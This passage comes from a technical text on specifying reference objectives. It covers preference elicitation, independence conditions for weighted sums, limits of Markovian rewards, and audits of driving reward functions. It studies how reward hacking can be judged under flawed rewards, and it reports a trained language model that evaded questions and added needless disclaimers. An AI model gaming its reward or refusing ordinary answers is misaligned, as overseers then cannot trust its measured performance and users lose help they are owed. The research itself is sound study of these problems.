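Repeating one method could show how much of the disagreement is random error, but it wouldn't separate these two views, because a method can give the same distorted answer every time. A better test would start some people with choices and others with matching, show them their inconsistencies, and let them revise. If both groups settled on similar weights and gave them again a month later, that would be good evidence that the weights existed all along. If people were equally happy with different weights depending on which method they started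 with, construction would be the more natural explanation.

Baron reports a 1999 study of health judgments in which different measures were more likely to agree after people had made their answers to each measure consistent. This suggests that people already had at least a rough trade-off in mind. It doesn't show that they have one for less familiar outcomes, such as those of a new AI system.

### Reconciling the answers

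Analysts don't usually accept the first set of numbers. Keeney and Raiffa, whom Baron quotes, advise pointing out any discrepancy and repeating part of the interview. They say people generally feel less sure of some answers than others, and so can usually make their answers consistent without contradicting anything they feel strongly about.

Baron tested a simple version of this with 58 people, who judged how bad health problems were, such as wearing a splint on a finger, a hand or a whole arm. If the finger splint is 50% as bad as the hand splint, and the hand splint is 40% as bad as the arm splint, the finger splint should be 20% as bad as the arm splint. People rated each pair separately and later rated all three again on one screen. Half of these screens also showed a set of consistent answers, which people were free to ignore.

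The table shows how many times larger the comparison between the mildest and the worst problem typically was than the product of the other two comparisons, which it should equal. In the time trade-off, people said how many days with the worse problem would equal 100 days with the milder one.

| | Direct judgment | Time trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Second answers, shown together | 1.2 | 1.3 |
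| Second answers, with suggestions | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Most of the improvement in consistency came from letting people see related questions together and answer again. A survey that asks each question once would not produce this improvement. But consistent answers can still be inaccurate, because people can be consistent about weights they have just made up.

In another of Baron's experiments, a program made 63 people adjust their answers until they were consistent, but let them decide which answers to change. Some of the questions involved a 50% chance of a side effect, which should count half as much as the side effect itself. People changed their answers more when the required adjustment brought them closer to this standard than when it took them further away. They seem to have had some sense of which answers were wrong, at least where simple arithmetic gave a right answer.

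An analyst could point out to the commuter that the choices imply a minute is worth 75 cents and the matching answer implies 50, then ask whether saving ten minutes is worth $6. If the commuter still can't decide, the analyst can record a range. Pöyhönen describes methods like this, in which people give intervals instead of single weights and narrow them until one option is clearly best. If a minute is worth between 36 and 75 cents, a $2 toll that saves ten minutes is worth paying and a $9 toll is not, but the range doesn't settle whether the $4.50 toll is.

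Pöyhönen thinks nobody should use these methods without an analyst to guide the consistency checks, but says we don't yet know whether an analyst is enough to prevent the biases.

### Learning a reward from choices

Reward learning usually relies on choices. People compare pairs of outcomes or chatbot answers, and a program fits a reward function to the comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the standard assumption, which is that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βV), where V is its value to the person. For two options, A and B, this gives the Bradley–Terry model:

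P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[V(A) − V(B)]))

The number β measures how reliably people choose the better option. When β is 0 they choose at random, and when it is large they almost always choose the better option. With the weights from the commuter's choices, the highway scores 0.66 for time and cost combined, and the back road scores 0.50. If β is 5, we would expect the commuter to choose the highway about 69% of the time.

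So fitting this model is another way to elicit weights. People don't have to produce numbers, and von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights fitted by regression were less biased by range than direct ratios. But the model treats mistakes as random, while the prominence effect pushes choices consistently towards the most important attribute. Collecting more choices gives a more precise estimate of the weights people use when choosing, but it doesn't close the gap between those weights and their matching answers. Asking how strongly people prefer an answer may not help either, given what Fischer and Hawkins found.

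That doesn't make matching the correct method. Slovic cautions that the research on reversals doesn't identify choices as people's true preferences, and the same caution applies to matching. A researcher who learns a reference from choices should say so, because a policy that scores badly against that reference might score well against one built from trade-offs.

Pooling choices from many people can also produce a misleading weight. Suppose half of the passengers value a minute at 20 cents and half at 80 cents. They would split evenly over a faster trip that costs an extra 50 cents for each minute saved, and a model fitted to the pooled choices could conclude that a minute is worth 50 cents to a typical passenger. Every passenger has a clear preference, but the model treats their disagreement as noise. Repeated choices from each passenger would distinguish the two.

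Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want richer models of how people make decisions, but acknowledge that these are hard to build. A list of known biases may leave out an important one. A program could try to learn the biases along with the preferences, but according to a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, which they cite, even a program that leans towards simple explanations can't rule out absurd ones, such as that people always choose what they like least. They consider reward learning suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on a common scale.

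### When people write the objective themselves

People can also specify an objective without answering questions about weights. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, compared two ways for non-experts to do this. Participants watched a video of a robot moving a suitcase, blocks being stacked or a self-driving car collecting a passenger, then tried to write an objective that would produce the same behaviour. They specified goals by listing the facts that should be true at the end, and rewards by filling in a table of points for taking particular actions when particular facts were true.

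In the main study, 15 people each wrote three goals and three rewards. Only 8 of the 45 goals were correct, compared with 21 of the 45 rewards, although the researchers had expected goals to be easier to get right. The most common mistake was to include something that was true only partway through, such as the robot holding the suitcase, which it had put down by the end.

When the researchers changed the videos to highlight facts that stopped being true, five new participants got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards right. In another version, where people gave points for facts alone, they got 10 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards right. A small change in presentation seems to have removed most of the difference between the two methods, though these samples are too small to show that the methods are equally good.

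People still preferred goals. Writing rewards took them about 80% longer than writing goals, and they rated it as more work (12.7 on a 20-point scale, compared with 9.4). A separate group of 15 people predicted behaviour from a finished objective about equally well with either method, choosing the right video 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards.

This study counted a reward as correct if it made the behaviour in the video optimal, and many different sets of numbers can do that. Even a table of zeros meets the definition, because it makes every behaviour equally good. Rani and colleagues call a reward underspecified if it also makes other behaviour optimal, as 4 of the 21 correct rewards did. The other 17 could still have had weights that would give bad results in a different situation.

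The participants could also see the target behaviour. A passenger writing a reference objective for a driverless taxi would first have to decide how much hard braking to accept for a faster trip, and could not learn that from a video.

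## When a weighted sum misstates what people want

Even with a list of attributes, sensible ranges, and weights that come out the same however the commuter is asked for them, a weighted sum can rank trips in an order the commuter would reject. In a weighted sum, a better score on one attribute makes up for a worse score on another at a fixed rate, no matter how good or bad the rest of the trip is. Decision analysts know exactly which preferences fit this pattern and have a quick test for it.

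### Three kinds of independence

The conditions, from weakest to strongest, are preferential, utility and additive independence.

Preferential independence concerns outcomes that are certain. Time and cost are preferentially independent of braking if the commuter trades time for money at the same rate on a smooth ride as on a rough one. A commuter who would pay 42 cents to cut a minute from a smooth ride but a dollar to cut a minute from a rough one violates the condition, and no weighted sum can represent those preferences.

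Utility independence requires that preferences between gambles on one attribute stay the same whatever the fixed levels of the others. Suppose the commuter normally prefers a certain 45-minute trip to a coin flip between 30 and 60 minutes. If a meeting starts in 40 minutes, the commuter may prefer the coin flip, since only the 30-minute trip gets there in time. A shorter trip is better with or without a meeting, so preferential independence holds even though utility independence fails.

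Additive independence holds if people choosing between gambles on several attributes care only about the probabilities for each attribute taken separately, and not about which levels occur together. Attema, l'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2019), in *Measuring Multivariate Risk Preferences in the Health Domain*, describe earlier studies of chronic illness that found a clear violation. People typically preferred a gamble between a long life without pain and a short life with pain over one between a long life with pain and a short life without it. If the probabilities are even, both gambles give the same chance of a long life and the same chance of pain, so additive independence requires indifference. The preference makes sense because freedom from pain is worth more to someone with more years to enjoy it.

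The standard test uses the best and worst levels of two attributes. The commuter could face these two coin flips:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 20 minutes, free | 60 minutes, $10 |
| One-of-each | 20 minutes, $10 | 60 minutes, free |

Both options give an even chance of a 20-minute trip and an even chance of a free one. With weights k₁ and k₂, each has an expected score of (k₁ + k₂)/2, so anyone whose preferences fit a weighted sum must be indifferent between them. Economists call people correlation averse if they prefer one-of-each, perhaps to avoid the risk of a trip that is both slow and expensive. They call people who prefer all-or-nothing correlation seeking.

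Peter Fishburn proved in 1965 that a weighted sum can represent someone's preferences between gambles if and only if additive independence holds. A policy's results vary from run to run, so choosing between two policies means choosing between two gambles.

### Adding an interaction term

If additive independence fails but each attribute is utility independent of the other, the formula needs only one more term. Keeney (1971), in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, derived formulas that rely on utility independence and showed that the weighted sum is a special case. For two attributes, the formula is

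U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

The scores u₁ and u₂ run from 0 to 1. The constant k₁ is the utility of an outcome with the best level of attribute 1 and the worst level of attribute 2, and k₂ is the utility of the reverse. Utility is 1 when both attributes are at their best levels and 0 when both are at their worst. If k₁ and k₂ add up to 1, the last term is zero and the utility is a weighted sum of the scores.

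The table compares a balanced outcome, which scores 0.5 on both attributes, with a lopsided one, which scores 1 and 0. It also gives the expected utility of the two coin flips.

| k₁ and k₂ | Balanced | Lopsided | All-or-nothing | One-of-each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 each | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 each (a weighted sum) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 each | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

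Constants of 0.3 suit attributes that are each of little use without the other. For example, a fast taxi is not much use to a passenger who arrives too sick to work. Constants of 0.7 suit attributes that can substitute for each other, such as a hospital's battery and its backup generator, since either one meets most of the hospital's need for backup power.

The extra term can change whether a policy appears to have hacked its reward. Suppose a baseline taxi scores 0.5 on both speed and comfort, while a trained one scores 1 on speed and 0.1 on comfort. Under an equal-weight sum, the trained taxi scores higher than the baseline, 0.55 to 0.50. With the extra term and constants of 0.3, it scores lower, 0.37 to 0.40.

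The interaction term is unreliable outside the original ranges. With constants of 0.3, each extra unit of u₁ adds 0.3 + 0.4u₂ to the total, which is negative if u₂ falls below −0.75. If comfort got that far below the worst level the analyst considered, a faster trip would lower the score. In *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, Fishburn and Keeney (1975) proved more generally that if utility can rise and fall without limit, a formula of this kind must either be additive or reverse some preferences. Researchers therefore have to be even more careful about range with an interaction term than with a sum.

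### How often people fail the test

Attema and colleagues gave the coin-flip test to 98 people at Erasmus University Rotterdam, who imagined having €240,000 and 40 more years to live. In one question, they chose between a coin flip for either €20,000 or nine extra years and a coin flip for either both or neither. Across three such questions, they chose the flip that guaranteed one of the two gains more than 76% of the time. When similar questions involved losing money and years, they chose the flip between losing both and losing neither 68% of the time.

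These choices were much too uneven to have come from indifferent people choosing at random, who would have split about evenly. Some may still reflect no real preference, because the participants couldn't say they were indifferent.

The formula with the interaction term also can't represent more than half of the participants (53 of 98), who were correlation averse for gains and correlation seeking for losses. The interaction constant, 1 − k₁ − k₂, has the same sign over the whole range, so it can't produce aversion in one part and seeking in another. None of these questions combined a gain on one attribute with a loss on the other, the combination we would expect from a policy that hacks its reward.

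Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, found a much weaker effect when people could express indifference. They offered 256 students pairs of payments at two different times, each either €5 or €10, and paid out one randomly chosen decision for real. The two payments were always equal in some pairs and always different in others. The students chose between each pair and various sums today, which showed how much the pair was worth to them. On average, they valued the always-different pairs about 6% to 8% more than the always-equal ones. However, more than a third were indifferent between the two kinds, as a weighted sum requires, and 12% to 17% preferred the always-equal pairs.

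Some of that indifference may come from the method. The list of sums went up in steps of €1, and a pair of payments averaged €15 in total, so a difference of 7% is about one step. Someone with a weak preference could easily have given the same answer for both pairs. In a 2019 experiment by Ebert and van de Kuilen, which didn't allow indifference, people made the correlation-averse choice 1.92 times out of 3 on average, whereas Rohde and Yu's participants were correlation averse in 1.24 cases.

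The evidence from health is stronger. The Health Utilities Index Mark 3 describes a person's health by eight attributes, such as vision, hearing and pain, each with five or six levels. *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions* (Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues, 2020) fitted a scoring formula for the index to interviews with 774 people in five Japanese cities. The paper measured losses of health on a scale from 0, for perfect health, to 1, for the worst level of all eight attributes at once.

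With the other seven attributes perfect, the worst level of a single attribute lowered the score by between 0.46 (hearing) and 0.63 (cognition). These eight losses add up to 4.50. In a weighted sum they would have to add up to 1, because a person with all eight problems is in the worst state on the scale. Dividing each loss by 4.50 would fix the total, but complete loss of vision would then lower the score by 0.13 instead of the 0.58 derived from people's answers.

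The index instead uses a multiplicative formula, which extends the interaction term to any number of attributes:

1 + KU = Π(1 + Kkᵢuᵢ)

Π means multiplying over the attributes. Here U and uᵢ measure losses, kᵢ is the loss from the worst level of attribute i alone, and K is set so that the total loss is 1 when every uᵢ is 1. K is positive if the kᵢ add up to less than 1 and negative if they add up to more. Noto and colleagues got a K of −0.998, so each further problem adds much less to the loss than it would on its own.

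People who imagine one severe disability may dwell on it and overrate the loss, but the weighted sum would be right only if they overrated these losses by a factor of 4.5 on average. *Development of the Incontinence Utility Index* reports a similar result for five attributes of urinary problems, with constants that added up to 2.08 in one group of respondents and 3.16 in another.

Noto and colleagues compared the formula with scores that 263 other people gave directly to 53 health states, and the agreement was 0.74, where 1 is perfect. They didn't report how well a weighted sum would have done. The formula is consistent with Attema and colleagues' results on losses because it gives the all-or-nothing gamble a higher expected utility. A coin flip between perfect health and losing both sight and hearing scores 0.61, compared with 0.48 for a coin flip between losing sight and losing hearing.

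### What a reward function can express

Reinforcement learning makes a similar assumption about whole runs. The expected return of a policy is

J = Σ d(s, a)R(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and d(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy does so, counting later times for less if rewards are discounted. The sum runs over all states and actions. Expected return is therefore linear in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action.

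Within a single step, R can combine attributes in any way. For example, the combined traffic formula gives a step 0 if there is a collision, whatever the speed. But R is summed across steps. If R depends only on the current braking, ten hard brakes in one taxi ride lower the total reward as much as one hard brake in each of ten rides (ignoring discounting), even if the one ride makes its passenger sick and the ten rides bother nobody.

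In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out when one reward function can replace several. They require the single reward to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one. This is the right standard for a reference objective, which has to grade bad policies as well as good ones. They prove that if any single reward function can reproduce a ranking based on several expected returns, a weighted sum of the original rewards can too. So, except in trivial cases, no single reward can reproduce a ranking that judges policies by their lowest return, gives one return absolute priority over another, or maximises one return once another has reached a threshold.

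A single reward function can't always reproduce the lowest-return rule. Suppose the highway scores 1 on time and 0 on comfort, and the back road scores 0 on time and 1 on comfort. A policy that picks either road with equal probability averages 0.5 on both, so the rule ranks it above always taking the same road, which has a lowest average of 0. But under any single reward function, the random policy's expected return is the average of the two roads' returns, so it can't be higher than both.

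The example also shows that a nonlinear rule can give different results depending on whether we apply it before or after averaging. None of the random policy's trips is balanced, so if the commuter takes the lowest score of each trip and then averages, the random policy scores 0, the same as the others. A researcher with a nonlinear reference has to specify the order.

Skalse and Abate prove another limit, which concerns caution. Someone might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble has a higher average. Economists usually represent this preference by averaging a curved function of the return, such as its logarithm. No reward function can reproduce that curve. If two reward functions rank all possible runs the same way, and each step of delay cuts a reward's weight by at most half, their returns differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant.

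Some goals depend on what an agent could have done. For example, the instruction "always be able to return to the start" requires the agent to keep a route back open, even if it never takes it. Skalse and Abate show that a designer who knows the environment in detail can write a reward that ranks policies correctly in it, but generally no single reward works in every environment.

These limits apply more to training rewards than to references, because a researcher who grades a finished policy can compute any function of the recorded runs. But if no single reward function can reproduce the reference, every proxy of the usual kind will rank some policies wrongly, so a wrong ranking doesn't show that the designer chose bad weights. Skalse and Abate leave open how much worse a policy could do when trained on an approximation.

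### The conditions behind a sum of rewards

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out what preferences must be like for a sum of rewards to represent them. The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed, is that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected total of a single reward. Bowling and colleagues start from preferences between gambles over whole histories and require five conditions:

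1. Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: preferences don't go round in a circle.
3. Independence: mixing the same third gamble into both options, with the same probability, doesn't reverse the preference.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: an event at the start of a history affects the value of what follows only by multiplying differences in value by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

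They prove that a reward for each step, together with the discount factor γ, can represent preferences if and only if those preferences meet all five conditions. The first four conditions, which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, guarantee that each whole history has a utility, but not that this utility is a sum over steps.

When γ is 1, the fifth condition is the coin-flip test applied to time. Suppose a coin flip decides between a good journey and a bad one, and a hard brake will be added to the start of one of them. The condition requires that the person not care which one. With a lower γ, an event can make everything after it matter less. A fatal crash, for example, could have a γ of 0.

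The preferences of the taxi passenger who gets sick after ten hard brakes violate the fifth condition, because a brake is worse if others came before it. The designer can fix this by letting the reward depend on the number of earlier hard brakes. Bowling and colleagues point out that if the reward can depend on the entire history, the first four conditions are enough.

A limit on an average violates the independence condition, and memory doesn't help. For example, a taxi company might want the fastest service that averages no more than five hard brakes per trip.

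| Driving style | Minutes | Hard brakes | Half of trips gentle: minutes | Half of trips gentle: hard brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 40 | 5 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Aggressive | 20 | 10 | 40 | 5 |
| Gentle | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

If every taxi drives the same way, the company must prefer moderate driving to aggressive driving, because aggressive driving breaks the limit. If half of its trips are gentle, driving the rest aggressively stays within the limit and is faster than driving them moderately, so the preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure.

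The company might decide that its limit was badly written, since passengers on the aggressive trips gain nothing from someone else's gentle ride. A limit on each trip would avoid the reversal. The violation is then a good reason to rewrite the reference rather than look for a more flexible kind of reward.

### Transforming rewards before adding them

Language models are an easier case because the reward usually comes once, after a complete answer, so the designer can combine the attributes of that answer in any way. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) tried this with two learned rewards, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They objected that a sum can score a very helpful but dangerous answer the same as one that is acceptable on both counts.

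They transform a reward r around a threshold τ. The version that worked best uses

- ln(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ
- β(r − τ) if r is at or below τ

The logarithm makes further gains count for less once an answer is good enough, and a β above 1 makes shortfalls count for more. The researchers transformed only the harmlessness reward, with β = 2 and τ = 0, and then added helpfulness as usual. These invented scores show the effect:

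| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plain sum | Sum after transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful but dangerous | 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Acceptable on both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.91 |

Gemma 2B, a small language model, was trained with the transformed reward. A larger language model then compared its answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. On harmlessness, the larger model called 55% of the comparisons ties and preferred the model trained with the transformed reward in 75% of the rest. On helpfulness, it preferred that model in 52% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

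The researchers also removed each half of the transformation in turn.

| Transformation of harmlessness | Harmlessness wins, excluding ties | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 75% | 55% | 52% |
| Logarithm above the threshold only | 88% | 82% | 7% |
| Double penalty below the threshold only | 65% | 52% | 60% |

With the logarithm alone, the model often avoided answering the question, which is harmless but unhelpful. The double penalty alone beat the plain sum on both measures, so it seems to account for most of the benefit.

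It's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the nonlinear shape. The baseline sum gave both rewards a weight of 1, while the double penalty also raises the average importance of harmlessness. A plain sum with more weight on harmlessness might have done nearly as well. The model trained on the equal-weight sum was also a weak baseline, since it sometimes padded its answers with disclaimers and smiley faces.

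Unlike a weighted sum, this transformation also needs a meaningful zero point. In the Bradley–Terry model, only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every harmlessness score would fit people's choices equally well but move many answers across the threshold. To use the transformation in a reference objective, someone would have to look at actual answers and decide the lowest acceptable harmlessness score.

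Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried several combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest average of the two win rates. That average is an equal-weight sum, so they still used a sum to choose the best version of this alternative to adding rewards.

### When a sum is close enough

Analysts who use weighted sums don't usually believe that additive independence holds exactly. They expect the error to be small if the attributes are well chosen or vary only over narrow ranges.

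We can check the claim about ranges with the Japanese health formula. The table compares its scores with what we get by adding up the loss each problem causes on its own. Perfect health scores 1 and death scores 0.

| Health state | Multiplicative formula | Adding separate losses |
|---|---|---|
| Second-best level of vision and hearing | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Second-best level of all eight attributes | 0.63 | 0.56 |
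| Worst level of vision and hearing | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Worst level of all eight attributes | −0.002 | −3.51 |

Adding works almost perfectly for two mild problems. With eight mild problems the error is noticeable, because each attribute interacts with seven others. With two severe problems, adding gives the person's state a value slightly below that of death, although the multiplicative formula gives it a value well above that.

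Rohde and Yu prove that when the two possible payments are close together, the strength of correlation aversion is proportional to the variance, so halving the gap between the payments cuts the aversion to about a quarter. The small stakes in their experiment may partly explain the weak effect, but we can't tell by comparing it with the study by Attema and colleagues, which used much larger stakes but also a different method.

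So the defence is sound for comparing policies that behave similarly, but a sum that is accurate near one outcome may be badly wrong near another. In the two-attribute formula with constants of 0.3, speed and comfort should have equal weights near the balanced outcome. Near an outcome that scores 1 on speed and 0 on comfort, a small gain in comfort is worth 0.7 per unit, and a small gain in speed is worth only 0.3. At the opposite extreme, these values are reversed. Optimisation tends to push policies towards such extremes, as in the traffic experiments, so the sum is least reliable for the policies most likely to be accused of reward hacking.

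Choosing better attributes can remove an interaction. If the commuter's attitude to travel time depends on when a meeting starts, the analyst can replace both attributes with minutes late. If passengers mind the tenth hard brake more than the first, the analyst can score how sick they feel instead of counting hard brakes. This requires some knowledge of why the attributes interact, and the replacement may be harder to measure.

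Analysts can also change the curves instead of the attributes. Taking logarithms turns the multiplicative formula into a sum of curved scores, which ranks outcomes that are certain in the same order but doesn't rank gambles correctly. With constants of 0.3, the sum of logarithms gives the two coin flips the same expected score, although their expected utilities are 0.50 and 0.30. The sum therefore works for comparing single trips but not for comparing policies by their average score over many trips.

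One extra question to passengers may be enough to decide whether the interaction matters. If k₁ and k₂ are equal, the trained taxi that scored 1 on speed and 0.1 on comfort beats the balanced baseline when both are above 0.375. The researcher could ask passengers to choose between a guaranteed trip with the best speed and worst comfort and a gamble with a 37.5% chance of the best trip on both counts and otherwise the worst on both. If they prefer the guaranteed trip, k₁ is above 0.375 and the trained taxi is an improvement.

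## Checking a reference objective by the trade-offs it implies

A gamble between the best and worst trips can help a researcher find a weight or test existing ones. To test them, the researcher works out which gamble the formula scores the same as a guaranteed outcome, then asks whether anyone would accept that gamble.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, ran this check on other researchers' reward functions for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and studied ten in detail. Only one of the ten specified its task completely, so they wrote to the other papers' authors for the missing details. Collisions seemed impossible in one of the ten tasks, which left nine functions to check.

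### Three trips and a gamble

The check compares three trips: one in which the car reaches its destination, one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway, and one in which it stays parked. Almost anyone would rank the successful trip first and the crash last, so a sensible reward function should rank the trips' total rewards the same way.

If it does, there is some probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected total:

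G(parked) = pG(success) + (1 − p)G(crash)

G is the total reward for a trip. Rearranging gives the number of successful trips for each crash:

p/(1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(parked)]

The crash happens halfway through a trip, so the distance driven per collision is this number plus 0.5, multiplied by the trip length.

The easiest function to work through by hand comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing junctions. The car loses 0.01 at every 0.2-second time step, loses 10 if it collides and gains 1 if it gets across. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing covers 20 metres in 4 seconds, or 20 steps. A car that never moves runs out of time after 20 seconds, or 100 steps.

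| Trip | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 × −0.01 + 1 | 0.8 |
| Parked | 100 × −0.01 | −1 |
| Crash halfway | 10 × −0.01 − 10 | −10.1 |

The objective ranks the outcomes in the right order, with a successful crossing at 0.8, staying parked at −1 and a crash at −10.1. Driving scores the same as staying parked when the car makes (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 1), or about 5.1, successful crossings per crash, so p, the probability of a successful crossing, is 0.835. Adding half a trip for the crossing that ends in the crash and multiplying by 20 metres gives 0.11 km per collision. A car that crashed on one crossing in six would score about as well as a parked car, and one that crashed slightly less often would score higher.

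The result also depends on the time limit, which has nothing to do with safety. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds instead of 20 when the car's view was blocked. With that limit, a parked car would lose 3 points instead of 1, and if nothing else changed, the break-even distance would fall to about 47 metres per collision. The distance falls because a lower score for parking lets a moving car crash more often and still score higher than a parked one.

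### What the published functions accepted

Seven of the nine functions failed because they gave the crash a higher total than staying parked. Under these functions, parking is never the better choice, however likely a crash is. One of the seven was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say nobody should hold it to real-world safety standards. The table shows the two functions that passed and three of the others.

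| Function | Success | Parked | Crash halfway | Break-even km per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isele and colleagues | 0.8 | −1 | −10.1 | 0.11 |
| LeTS-Drive | −31 | −120 | −2,342 | 1.02 |
| CARLA | 1,003 | 0 | 501 | None |
| CIRL | 36,000 | 0 | 16,900 | None |
| Wang and colleagues | 550 | −3,711 | 175 | None |

The failures have different causes. The function published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage. The penalty for wrecking the car therefore equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress, not counting the progress the car would have made if it had kept driving. CIRL, a method for vision-based driving, rewards speed ten times a second, so a car at 60 km/h offsets the penalty of 100 for hitting another vehicle in less than a fifth of a second. The penalty for one second in the oncoming lane is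 ten times as large as the one for the collision. Wang and colleagues' function heavily penalises a car for not moving at the desired speed, which is why parking scores so badly.

Knox and colleagues had to assume some trip lengths and speeds, but the main result doesn't seem to depend on them. With CIRL's function, for example, crashing scores higher than staying parked on any trip longer than about 60 metres.

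LeTS-Drive, a method for driving through crowds, had the most cautious function. Even so, Knox and colleagues calculate that it would favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. That puts the teenagers at roughly 2,000 km per collision. (The paper prints a total of −516 for the LeTS-Drive crash, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The formula gives −2,342, and this is the figure that produces the published 1.02 km.)

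The comparison with teenagers is rough. The human figures cover police-reported collisions on all kinds of road, while the simulated cars were crossing junctions or avoiding pedestrians, where we expect more collisions per kilometre. The LeTS-Drive penalty rises with the square of the speed, and Knox and colleagues assumed a crash at walking pace. If the car hit something at 36 km/h and nothing else changed, the break-even distance would be about 45 km, still far short of 2,000 km.

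They also left out discounting. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calculates its effect for a typical driving simulator with ten steps a second. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 46 seconds away counts for 1% of its full value. With 0.9, the factor CIRL used, a reward falls to 1% when it is only 4.4 seconds away. A reward function can therefore specify a large crash penalty that counts for almost nothing when the crash is a minute away.

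One practical argument for low crash penalties is that a program that has just started learning crashes constantly, and if the penalty is very high, it may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or beginning with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, someone has to specify the true value, and the reference objective should use it because a finished policy doesn't need encouragement to practise.

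These results show how bad a standard one of these reward functions would be if a later researcher took it as the ground truth, as later papers did with several of the pandemic, glucose and traffic proxies. They don't show that the original researchers judged cars by absurd standards, because most of the original papers did not use the training reward as their main measure of success.

Writing a better function is hard even for people who know about these mistakes. Knox and colleagues tried measuring progress as the fraction of the route completed. This gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway and to one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though the researchers would much prefer the second.

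### Designing rewards by trial and error

Eight of the ten research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions. All eight had chosen attributes and weights, trained a car, watched how it drove and changed the function until they were satisfied. The practice extends beyond driving. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, reports a survey of 24 experts in reinforcement learning, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

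The designer risks ending up with a reward function that suits only one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where an agent has to drink before it can eat. The task score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such functions, ranked the functions by the task score they led to, and repeated this with different settings of the same algorithm. The correlations between the rankings were only 0.04 to 0.12, although the rankings should have been similar if some functions were simply better than others. For 107 functions that experts had written, the correlations between different algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One function led to a total task score of about 232,000 with one algorithm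 and 107 with another. The gap shrank but remained when they repeated the comparison 30 times.

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, from advanced undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher, design reward functions for this task. Of the 22 whose work could be assessed for overfitting, 15 (68%) had abandoned a function that did far better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a fairly loose criterion for overfitting, since one better attempt on one algorithm was enough to meet it.

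A more basic problem was that 53% submitted functions that failed to express the task in at least some layouts of the grid. Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by asking how good each state was, without working out how much reward an agent could collect over a whole run. One of them gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this function is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible on its own.

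Comparing whole runs would have exposed the mistake. An agent that never eats but is never thirsty collects 0.3 × 200, or 60. An agent that is neither hungry nor thirsty for 80 steps, only hungry for 70 and both for 50 collects 80 + 21 − 50, or 51. The function therefore ranks the agent that never eats above the one that spends 80 steps neither hungry nor thirsty.

The study used one toy task, so the percentages may not carry over to other work, but the reason for concern does. If someone adjusts a reference objective until a particular policy gets the score it seems to deserve, the score is no longer independent evidence about that policy. Knox and colleagues allow a designer to revise the true objective after watching a policy, provided the behaviour has taught the designer something about what matters. A designer who sees a car parked on a ramp has a good reason to start measuring whether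 every car arrives, whereas lowering the crash penalty because the car didn't move is a change made to help the algorithm.

### Scoring a function against a ranking

Comparing three trips gives a pass or a fail. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for partial agreement, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some runs, or gambles between runs, and the researcher ranks them again by expected total reward. The coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

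σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used this coefficient to measure how much of a formula was preserved when it was put into words and then turned back into code.

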